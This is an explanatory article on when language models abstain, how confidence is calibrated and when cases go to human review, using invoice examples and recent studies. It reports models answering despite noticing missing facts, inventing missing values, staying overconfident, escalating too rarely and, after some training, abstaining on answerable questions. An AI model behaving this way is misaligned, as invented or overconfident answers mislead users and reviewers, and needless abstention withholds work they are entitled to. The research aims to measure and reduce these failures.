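| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Example |
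|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | "Will this supplier still exist in 2060?" |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "Why did the supplier cancel this invoice?" (it didn't) |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | "Who runs this supplier now?" |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | "Is this invoice too long?" |
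| Underspecified context | The material lacks a key detail | "How much do we owe?" with no payment date |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | "What is the total?" with two invoices attached |

The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3.1. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the individual scores are out of date, but it is still worth checking whether their successors show the same patterns.

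Abstention recall was almost perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical diagnosis questions. The models seldom abstained when they shouldn't have, so their main fault was answering too often.

Larger models were barely better at abstaining. Averaged over all the datasets, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same recall. More accurate models weren't reliably better either. They tended to abstain better on the grade-school mathematics problems but worse on questions about events after their training.

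Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, helped somewhat. When the prompt described the situations that call for abstention, recall rose without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that such a prompt enables models to reason about uncertainty, but a company can add one in minutes.

The most worrying result for work with documents is that training on example responses sharply reduced abstention when the context lacked a detail, though it improved abstention in most scenarios. The team found this by comparing successive versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The researchers suggest that the examples contained too few questions with underspecified context. Abstention got worse overall in a later stage, when the developers rewarded answers that a program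 could verify.

### Does reasoning make abstention worse?

*Reasoning models* write out long working before they answer. They usually learn to do so through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that earn a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models usually do best.

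Letting s1.1 write more working, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), improved its accuracy, but its abstention either stayed about the same or got worse. The same happened with the DeepSeek model, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The 24 percent figure comes from only two pairs of models.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, repeated the comparison with six pairs of newer open models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. Every model's prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The ordinary models did better at abstaining than at answering, although this result came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, and worse than the human participants. They wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions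 as for answerable ones, whereas people spent about the same time on both.

The replication makes the original finding more credible, but it isn't fully independent, because half of its test questions came from AbstentionBench. It also doesn't show that reasoning itself makes models worse at abstaining. The likelier cause, which Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect, is a reward that gives credit only for correct answers and so never teaches a model to abstain. If so, adding unanswerable questions to the training should reverse the effect.

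### Noticing the gap but answering anyway

A reasoning model's chain of thought sometimes mentions that a fact is missing, but the model then answers as if the fact had been given. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. A judging model checked whether the chain of thought identified the missing information and whether the final reply abstained. The judge's labels matched human labels on about 96 percent of a sample for each task.

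The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on mathematics problems with missing facts and on four parts of AbstentionBench, including MediQ. The DeepSeek model detected the missing information in 45.3 percent of incomplete questions but abstained on only 18.6 percent, so it answered about a quarter of them despite detecting the problem. Qwen3 detected it in 52.9 percent and abstained on 21.1 percent.

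In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or could not be solved. The models abstained on 17.9 to 52.5 percent of the problems. In both model families with more than one size, the larger model abstained more often, so the finding that size barely matters may not hold everywhere.

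When the models failed, they sometimes invented the missing fact and gave an answer, but all five more often reached the 10,000-token limit before finishing. An accounts department would prefer the second failure, because an unfinished reply is easier to spot than an invented total.

To find out whether the models had recognised the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. The models abstained during at least one interruption in 53 to 85 percent of the unfinished cases, but in only 19 to 47 percent of the cases with invented answers. When the researchers instead asked why the question was unanswerable, the models explained correctly in 81 to 99 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence that they had recognised the flaw, because the request itself reveals that the question has no answer.

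Probes trained on the models' internal states also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, with over 80 percent accuracy in most models by the end of the working. Some of this accuracy could come from the wording of the questions, as Wagner's word-count result showed. The clearest evidence is still the working that Gu and colleagues examined, where the model mentions the gap. It shows that models often answer despite detecting a problem, but that in many cases they don't detect one.

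### Training models to stop

Gu and colleagues' remedy, called Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. In one of their examples, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices remain. The model first lists the given facts, notes that the total number of slices is missing, and writes "UNANSWERABLE". It must then stop and abstain.

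The model learned this format from 1,091 examples and was then trained to use it with reinforcement learning. Correct answers and correct abstentions scored 1, wrong answers scored 0, and abstaining on a complete question scored −1. The model also received points for following the format and for giving a final reply that matched its verdict. A small adjustment for length discouraged it from continuing after it should have stopped.

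The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones. One was a prompt telling the model to check for missing information first. The other, "plain training" in the table, used the same points for answers and abstentions without the special format.

| Model and method | Noticed missing information | Abstained on incomplete questions | Avoidable abstention | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
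| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, plain training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3, plain training | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

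After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained almost every time they detected that a question was missing information. Qwen3 still failed to detect this in 27 percent of incomplete questions, and a rule about what to do after detection can't help with those.

Gu and colleagues describe the drop in performance on complete questions as mild, but it may be larger than that. The last column probably counts only the questions that a model answered, because the paper lists one intermediate version with 76.8 percent answered and 89.0 percent correct. If so, the DeepSeek model's correct answers fell from about 92 to about 80 per 100 complete questions, and Qwen3's from about 98 to 88. They also trained each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

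Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many documents are incomplete. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices lack a necessary fact. At the rates in the table, Qwen3 with the prompt alone would abstain on about 33 of those 50 and on 11 complete invoices. With Judge-Then-Solve, it would abstain on only three more incomplete invoices, but on about 50 complete ones. The DeepSeek model would gain much more, abstaining on 44 incomplete invoices instead of about 26, but it would also abstain on 72 complete invoices instead of 4.

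*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* tries to shorten the working after the model has found the gap. In the original models, the first quarter of the working, at most, was enough to identify what was missing. If the working has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

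A model that notices the gap in sentence 5 and eventually abstains earns a reward of 0.625 if it writes 20 sentences, but about 0.92 if it stops after sentence 6. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention of the gap, but the researchers found no sign of this.

The study trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Average abstention recall rose by 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, or by 14.7 percent according to the abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the models' reasoning became 44 percent shorter. A simple length penalty reduced accuracy by 9 points. The main results don't include an avoidable abstention rate, so part of the downside is unclear.

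Rewarding only correctness also improved abstention in this experiment, because about 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable and abstaining on them counted as correct. Plain training had the same effect in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Both results support the view that reasoning training harms abstention mainly when it rewards only answers. However, both experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters and tested them on parts of AbstentionBench.

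*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026) studies questions that have an answer the model may be unable to find. The obvious reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value *c* between the two for abstaining. In several of the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward produced a model that always abstained. Once a model answers "I don't know" on nearly every attempt, training has hardly any correct answers left to reinforce.

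The paper's solution is to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of a correct answer) + *c* × log(1 − probability of a wrong answer)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that almost never answers correctly gets a very poor score, and training keeps pushing it to solve problems. Only correct answers matter when *c* is 0, but avoiding errors matters most as *c* approaches 1.

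The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on math problems. Each problem ended with one of five instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", so that users could later choose how cautious the model should be. On problems from AIME, a difficult math competition, the most cautious instruction cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while its rate of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

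These figures imply that the cautious model abstained on at least 73 percent of the AIME problems. All the problems have answers, so a test with twins would count every abstention as avoidable, even though nearly all of them replaced wrong answers. The paper acknowledges that AbstentionBench makes no allowance for answerable questions beyond a model's ability.

The training carried over to AbstentionBench to some extent. The trained model's F1 score for abstention was 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction and 0.677 with the most cautious one, while an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. The comparison is rough, because the trained model had to write an exact phrase to abstain, while a judging model assessed whether the ordinary one had abstained. The improvement is also smaller than it seems, because about 45 percent of the sampled questions were unanswerable, so a model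 that abstained on every question in the sample would score about 0.62.

Developers can also increase abstention without retraining a model. Liu and colleagues monitored a model as it worked for signs that it had detected an unanswerable question, then intervened to make it more likely to abstain. With one 8-billion-parameter model, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9 to 60.9 percent, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62.0 to 60.9 percent. Like the probes for misread documents, this method needs access to the model's internal states.

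### Medical questions with missing details

Machcha and colleagues measured how often models abstained and how uncertain they were on MedAbstain, their set of complete and incomplete medical exam questions. They measured uncertainty as the number of answer choices a model needs to keep so that the correct one is among them at least 90 percent of the time. This number ranges from one for a confident model to several for an uncertain one.

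Offering the option to abstain generally affected the models more than removing the details did. Abstention was highest when the researchers did both. Using larger models, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Some models didn't fit this pattern. For example, GPT-4.1's uncertainty didn't always rise when it could abstain.

This result gives little reason to expect models to notice an incomplete patient history on their own. It also resembles Ling and colleagues' finding that models favor an "Unknown" option even when a question has an answer. However, part of the rise in uncertainty may come from the format, because the model has one more option to keep.

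### What a public score predicts about your own documents

A public score applies only to the model and prompt tested. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues also compared commercial and open models, which abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of incomplete questions despite doing well on complete ones. Commercial models released since then may behave differently. Before relying on one, a company should look for abstention results in its *system card*, the developer's published account of how it tested the model, and in independent tests of the same version.

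An average over many kinds of question can hide a poor result on the kind that matters. If a model abstains correctly on every question in five of AbstentionBench's scenarios but on only 40 percent of those with underspecified context, its average is 90 percent, yet it would still guess on most invoices like the conditional one. A company that processes documents should look first at the result for underspecified context. Kirichenko and colleagues found that no model was consistently best across the datasets, so the ranking of models can change with the kind of question.

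Even the right category may not resemble the company's files. AbstentionBench consists of text questions, so it doesn't test how a model handles a stained digit or a misaligned column. Models may also have seen the questions before. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* warns that its test questions have been public for years and may have been in the original models' training data. It also trained its models on other questions from the same benchmarks, so their improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar documents.

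Public scores are still useful for choosing which models to try. A model that does poorly on questions with missing context will probably guess on incomplete invoices too, particularly if the researchers used a prompt that invited abstention. A good result is less informative, because the model may behave differently with the company's own prompt and documents. The company can check this by running the model on its own incomplete invoices and a complete version of each. If the model handles both versions correctly in all of 30 new pairs, its true failure rate on similar pairs is probably below 10 percent.

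## How is confidence checked when more than one answer is defensible?

Testing a model on paired invoices shows whether it answers and abstains when it should, but not whether its confidence scores are calibrated. Calibration is fairly simple to check when every item has one correct answer, but when competent people disagree, the result depends on whose answer counts as correct. The usual choice is the majority vote, which favours overconfident models.

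### Two measures of calibration

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups called bins, then compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With *N* answers in total and *n* in a given bin,

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model reads 100 legible invoices. It gives 90 percent confidence on 50 of them and gets 40 right, then gives 60 percent on the other 50 and gets 30 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 80 percent, 10 points below the stated confidence, and the second bin matches exactly, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, or 5 points.

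The *Brier score* needs no bins. Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the confidence. A right answer at 90 percent adds 0.01, while a wrong one adds 0.81. For the same invoices:

(40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.205

Lower is better on both measures, but they can rank models differently. A model that gave 70 percent confidence to all 100 answers and got 70 right would have an ECE of zero, even though its identical confidence levels couldn't help anyone find the 30 mistakes. Its Brier score would be 0.21, slightly worse than 0.205, because the Brier score also improves when a model gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

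### Is the answer right, or is the question answerable?

A confidence score can refer to two different things, and a single number often hides which one.

| Question | Confidence that the answer is right | Confidence that the question can be answered |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the whole invoice | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Amount due on the conditional invoice, if the company pays 95% of invoices within ten days | 95% for 1,176 euros | Near 0% |
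| Total on the damaged invoice | About 10% for any one total | Near 0% |
| Portuguese tax rate in 2009, for a model with a vague memory of it | Perhaps 40% | Near 100% |

The conditional invoice is the dangerous case because a system that answers whenever the first score exceeds 90 percent would report 1,176 euros, even though the file doesn't determine the amount. Wagner's experiment showed that a score can be good for detecting wrong answers but poor for detecting unanswerable questions.

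Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared causes of uncertainty using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one is ambiguous because it lacks a necessary detail. The researchers tested many ways of computing confidence on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The confidence scores tracked correctness best on the single-answer questions. On the ambiguous questions, the models mostly picked one reading and answered it with apparent confidence.

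Questions with several correct answers cause the opposite problem. If a model knows ten desert animals and considers them equally good answers to "Name an animal that lives in the desert", each gets a probability of 10 percent, so the score looks low even though any of the ten would be right. No method was best for all three kinds of question, but asking the model to state its confidence worked comparatively well on the ambiguous ones, especially with the two larger models.

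Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train one small classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous and another to predict whether the answer is wrong, then use the first prediction to adjust the second. One example is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", where 256 is the total and 21 is the number before the difficulty stops rising. For this question, a predictor that used only the variation among the model's answers gave a 73.8 percent chance of error. Adding the ambiguity score lowered this to 0.0 percent.

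That is an improvement if either number counts as correct, as it does in their experiment. In an abstention test, "256" alone would still be a guess about what the user meant, so the tester needs to look at the ambiguity score. That score was only a fairly weak sign of ambiguity. The Pac-Man question scored 0.53, while a question about the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one answer, scored 0.44. Across five models and three datasets, the classifier ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one 61 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

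### When experts split 70 to 30

Suppose a test set contains 100 supplier letters with the clause "2 percent off within 10 days". For every letter, 70 percent of experts say the ten days run from the invoice date and 30 percent say they run from arrival. The tester stores the majority answer, "invoice date", as the correct answer. Two models choose "invoice date" every time, one with 100 percent confidence and the other with 70 percent.

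| | Model at 100% | Model at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the stored votes | 100% | 100% |
| ECE against the stored votes | 0 points | 30 points |
| Chance that a randomly chosen expert agrees | 70% | 70% |
| ECE against a randomly chosen expert | 30 points | 0 points |

The first model looks perfectly calibrated when scored against the votes, but it is 30 points overconfident when scored against a randomly chosen expert. The second looks badly underconfident against the votes but is perfectly calibrated against the expert.

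The Brier score reverses in the same way. When the target is a set of percentages, the score adds up the squared differences over all possible answers. Against the experts' split, the first model scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 and the second scores zero. Against the votes, the two scores swap.

The experts' percentages are a sensible target for the model's confidence only where expert judgement is the standard, such as whether a letter sounds threatening. They are the wrong target for a hidden fact. If 70 percent of clerks guess that the stained digit is a 2, that doesn't mean it has a 70 percent chance of being a 2. The percentages also stop mattering once the person responsible for the payment terms has ruled on the clause.

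### Experiments with many annotators

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that the problem occurs with real judgements. The study used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On about 1,500 pairs, the study compared the language model RoBERTa with a hypothetical "oracle" that always reproduces the human percentages. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14.

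The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100 percent. It does badly because its average confidence is only about 75 percent. This gap is larger than it would be on ordinary text because ChaosNLI uses pairs chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

Baan and colleagues also tested *temperature scaling*, the standard fix for poor calibration. It divides a model's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. Raising *T* above 1 evens out the probabilities (at *T* = 2, a 90–10 split becomes 75–25), while lowering it below 1 makes them more extreme, but the order of the answers stays the same.

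Scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. Baan and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's percentages and the human ones, as half the sum of the absolute differences. By this measure, the model at 100 percent in the letter example is 0.3 from the experts. Scaling reduced RoBERTa's average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22, and it left fewer items that matched the human percentages almost exactly. Estimates based on just 20 of the 100 human votes were far closer to the human percentages.

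*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures expected calibration error (ECE) in both ways. *Voted ECE* uses the majority label, while *true-label ECE* uses a label drawn at random according to the human percentages, averaged over 100 draws. The first test used artificial data in three groups, one with a 70 to 30 split. Fitting the temperature *T* to the majority labels lowered voted ECE from 3.25 to 1.11 percent but raised true-label ECE from 6.26 to 9.64 percent. The fitted *T* was 0.62, which made the probabilities more extreme when the ambiguous group needed less extreme ones.

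They then tried eight combinations of models and real datasets. These four show the true-label ECE for one model on each dataset.

| Dataset | No scaling | *T* fitted to votes | *T* fitted to human percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin conditions) | 25.87% | 18.72% | 9.76% |
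| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.13% |

Fitting to the votes reduced the error in all eight combinations, so it doesn't always cause the harm seen in the artificial example. It still left far more error than fitting to the human percentages. CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels per photograph, and ChaosNLI provide stronger evidence than the skin datasets, where the researchers simulated the disagreeing dermatologists.

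The choice of target mattered more than how sophisticated the method was. When both were fitted to the votes, a correction with many parameters did worse than simple temperature scaling in seven of the eight combinations.

Fitting *T* to one label per item, each from a randomly chosen person, gave nearly the same true-label ECE as fitting it to the full percentages, within 0.6 points in every combination. In the letter example, about 30 of the 100 labels would be "arrival", so the set as a whole would still reflect the disagreement, whereas majority voting removes it from every item. A company could therefore choose an expert at random for each letter, which costs less than having three experts vote on all of them.

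When only the majority-vote labels are available, Tao and colleagues suggest softening them by the model's average uncertainty. This reduced true-label ECE by 9 to 77 percent compared with standard temperature scaling. The range is wide because a model's uncertainty is sometimes a poor measure of how much people disagree.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found the same problem using the Brier score. The study fitted *T* once to majority labels and once to human percentages, then scored both fits against the human percentages on fresh items. Fitting to majority labels gave a worse score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average gap was 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs.

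The direction of the gap is unsurprising because the second *T* was chosen to minimise this score, but its size suggests that majority labels do much more damage on text than on simple photographs. The language models had at most 340 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to current systems. Dogah also found that the gap grew with model size on one part of ChaosNLI and shrank on the other. Where it grew, the largest model was also the least accurate, so size may not have been the cause.

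### Why a model's probabilities cannot explain its doubt

When a model divides its probability between two answers, the question may really have two defensible answers, or the model may not know the right one. Tomov and colleagues show that the probabilities alone can't reveal which. Let *p*\* be the true distribution of answers and *p* the model's distribution. Then

total uncertainty = H(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*)

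The first term, the *entropy* of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part and measures how spread out the answers are. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the epistemic part and measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is zero only when the two distributions match.

H(*p*\*) = −sum of *p*\* log *p*\*

KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) = sum of *p*\* log(*p*\*/*p*)

With natural logarithms and a true split of 0.7 to 0.3, two models compare as follows.

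| Model's distribution *p* | Entropy of *p* | True entropy H(*p*\*) | Epistemic error KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.39 |

A tester can see only the entropy of the model's distribution *p*. Judged by entropy, the first model looks unsure although its distribution is exactly right, and the second looks sure although its distribution is far off.

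No formula can determine the epistemic error from the model's distribution alone, because the same distribution can have different errors depending on the true distribution. If the true distribution over the *K* answers is identical to the model's, the error is zero. If only the model's least likely answer is correct, the error is at least log *K*, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/*K*. For example, if the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the error could be 0 or, if the second answer is certain, 1.20.

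The difficulty disappears if every question has one correct answer. The true entropy is then zero, and the epistemic error is −log of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have assigned much to the correct answer, so high entropy guarantees a large error. A well-trained model with low entropy is usually right. This explains why confidence measures can do well on ordinary question sets and fail on ambiguous ones.

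To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues used six versions of open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and seven measures of uncertainty. For each measure, they compared pairs of questions and counted how often the question with the larger epistemic error also had the higher uncertainty. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Question set | Scores |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one correct answer) | 0.65 to 0.91 |
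| MAQA\* (several correct answers) | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| AmbigQA\* (ambiguous wording) | 0.56 to 0.67 |

*Semantic entropy*, a common measure, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates how spread out the groups are. With one version of Gemma 3, it scored 0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 on MAQA\* and 0.66 on AmbigQA\*. Tomov and colleagues call the results on ambiguous data near-random, which is fair for most of the MAQA\* scores, though a score of 0.67 still carries some information. Errors in the "true" distributions, which are estimated from Wikipedia counts, could also explain part of the drop, but the researchers reached the same conclusion after adding random changes to those estimates.

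The proof covers only scores calculated from the model's own distribution. A method can do better if it has information from elsewhere, such as the labelled examples of ambiguity that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used for training. Test cases with twins also provide such information. If a model gives 50 percent each to 1,200 and 1,700 euros, the score doesn't show whether the digit is unreadable or the model reads badly, but the tester knows which it is because they added the stain.

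### A set of answers instead of one score

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers instead of relying on a single score. The tester chooses how often the set should contain the correct answer, for example at least 90 percent of the time. The guarantee holds on average over many cases, if the new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

1. Note the probability that the model gave to the correct answer on each invoice.
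2. Sort these probabilities and find the tenth lowest. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. On a new invoice, keep every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 1,200 euros, 0.3 to 1,700 and 0.1 to 1,900, the set contains 1,200 and 1,700. Because the set contains two amounts, there is good reason not to pay either yet.

Majority-vote labels make this method less reliable too. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) applied it to photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. When they used voted labels and aimed for 72 percent coverage (how often the set contains the correct label), coverage measured against the experts' own labels fell short by 10 percent on average.

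Their remedy is to replace each vote with labels drawn at random in proportion to the experts' support. One draw per photograph preserves the full guarantee. Several draws give steadier results but weaken the proven guarantee, so a 90 percent target ensures only 80 percent coverage. In their experiments, coverage still stayed close to the target.

This is only a partial answer because the guarantee holds on average, not for each case, so a question can have more than one defensible answer even when its set contains only one. In the letter example, a set containing only "invoice date" matches a randomly chosen expert 70 percent of the time. Using that set for every letter would meet a 70 percent target but always leave out the other defensible reading. A 90 percent target would require both readings in two thirds of the sets, and the rest could still leave one out.

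### How many cases does a calibration check need?

A collection of 50 fixtures is too small to measure calibration well. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, the standard error of an accuracy measured on *n* cases is

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

With 50 cases, the standard error is 7 points at an accuracy of 50 percent and 4 points at 90 percent. So if the measured accuracy is 50 percent, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent.

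Chance affects expected calibration error (ECE) more, because each bin contains only some of the cases and errors in opposite directions don't cancel between bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers, ten at each of five confidence levels from 50 to 90 percent. Its true ECE is zero, but chance alone would produce a measured ECE of about 10 percentage points on average. With 1,000 answers spread evenly across the same levels, the average would still be about 2 points.

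Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) used sets this small in *Know What You do not Know*. They damaged images at five levels of severity and asked GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro Vision, all since replaced, to answer questions and state their confidence. In one example, GPT-4V correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear with 95 percent confidence. When they added some noise to the image, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95 percent confidence.

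ECE generally rose with the severity of the image damage, which is plausible, but each measurement used at most 36 easier or 29 harder questions. Although the study collected over 3,700 answers, many were about the same few images. It reasonably left refusals out of the ECE, because a refusal has no confidence score and is neither right nor wrong. However, this could leave even fewer scored answers for the most heavily damaged images. It also lets a model improve its ECE by refusing the hardest cases, so a tester should report coverage alongside ECE.

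Adding more fixtures wouldn't make them representative, because a tester chooses them for their ambiguity. Suppose a model gives 90 percent confidence on each of 1,000 invoices and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. It gets 893 of the 950 ordinary invoices right, or 94 percent, but only 7 of the 50 ambiguous ones, or 14 percent, so it is 76 points overconfident on the ambiguous invoices. Testing either group alone wouldn't show the model's overall calibration. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where errors after ordinary temperature scaling grew steadily with human disagreement.

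Fixtures are much better at catching changes in the scores. The tester can store each fixture's confidence from the last accepted release and compare it with the new one. Because both releases are tested on the same cases, differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. If the changes on individual fixtures have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change over 50 fixtures has a standard error of 1.4 points. A rise from 20 to 35 percent in the average confidence given to a single total on damaged invoices would then be far too large to be chance variation. That rise would be a bad sign, since nothing on those pages supports more confidence, though the same rise on the twins could be an improvement.

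Fixtures also make it easy to check the score for whether a question can be answered, because the tester knows the correct value for every case. Each unambiguous twin should score clearly higher than its ambiguous version. If a new release reverses that order on some pairs, it has got worse at telling the two versions apart.

To measure calibration, the tester needs a separate random sample of the documents the system receives in use, with ambiguous ones included as often as they occur. About 1,100 documents would be enough to estimate accuracy to within 3 percentage points at worst, but separate figures for each confidence level would need more. Fitting a correction takes fewer examples. Tao and colleagues found that about 250 labelled photographs were enough to fit *T*, but they used another 5,000 to check the result.

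## When should a case go to a human, and do models choose well?

Once a company knows how far it can trust a model's confidence, it can use that confidence to decide which cases a person should check. The right confidence cut-off depends on how the cost of a check compares with the cost of a mistake.

### The cost rule

Suppose a human review costs *c*, and an error that nobody catches costs *R* times as much. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, escalating costs *c*, while acting on the answer costs (1 − *p*)*Rc* on average. Escalating is cheaper when

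*c* < (1 − *p*)*Rc*, which means *p* < 1 − 1/*R*

If a clerk's check costs 5 euros and a wrong payment costs 20, *R* is 4 and the threshold is 75 percent. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected loss of 6 euros, so it is worth checking. At 80 percent the expected loss is 4 euros, which is less than the check costs. This is Chow's rule again, with *t* equal to 1/*R*.

An overconfident model escalates too few cases. If it overstates its chance of being right by 10 points, it reports 75 percent when the true chance is 65 percent. With *R* at 4, it then escalates only when the true chance is below 65 percent, and acts on every case between 65 and 75 percent, all of which should have gone to the clerk. The last column below gives the average extra cost of each such case, assuming they are spread evenly across that range.

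| *R* | Correct threshold | Threshold with 10 points of overconfidence | Extra cost per case in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 0.1 reviews |
| 4 | 75% | 65% | 0.2 reviews |
| 20 | 95% | 85% | 1 review |
| 50 | 98% | 88% | 2.5 reviews |

The same bias therefore does much more harm when errors are expensive. Underconfidence also costs money, because people check answers that were good enough to use.

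### What thresholds do models use?

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario and made a prediction. The scenario usually included a statement about accuracy, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50 percent. The last column below gives the cost ratio that would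 justify that threshold under the cost rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | *R* that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100 percent means the fitted line stays above 50 percent even at perfect accuracy. The prompts in these runs didn't mention costs, so most of the thresholds would suit some company, but nobody could have guessed them. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. In a separate experiment, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts the natural threshold of Gemma 27B at 38.6 percent, which would make sense only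 if an error cost about 1.6 times as much as abstaining.

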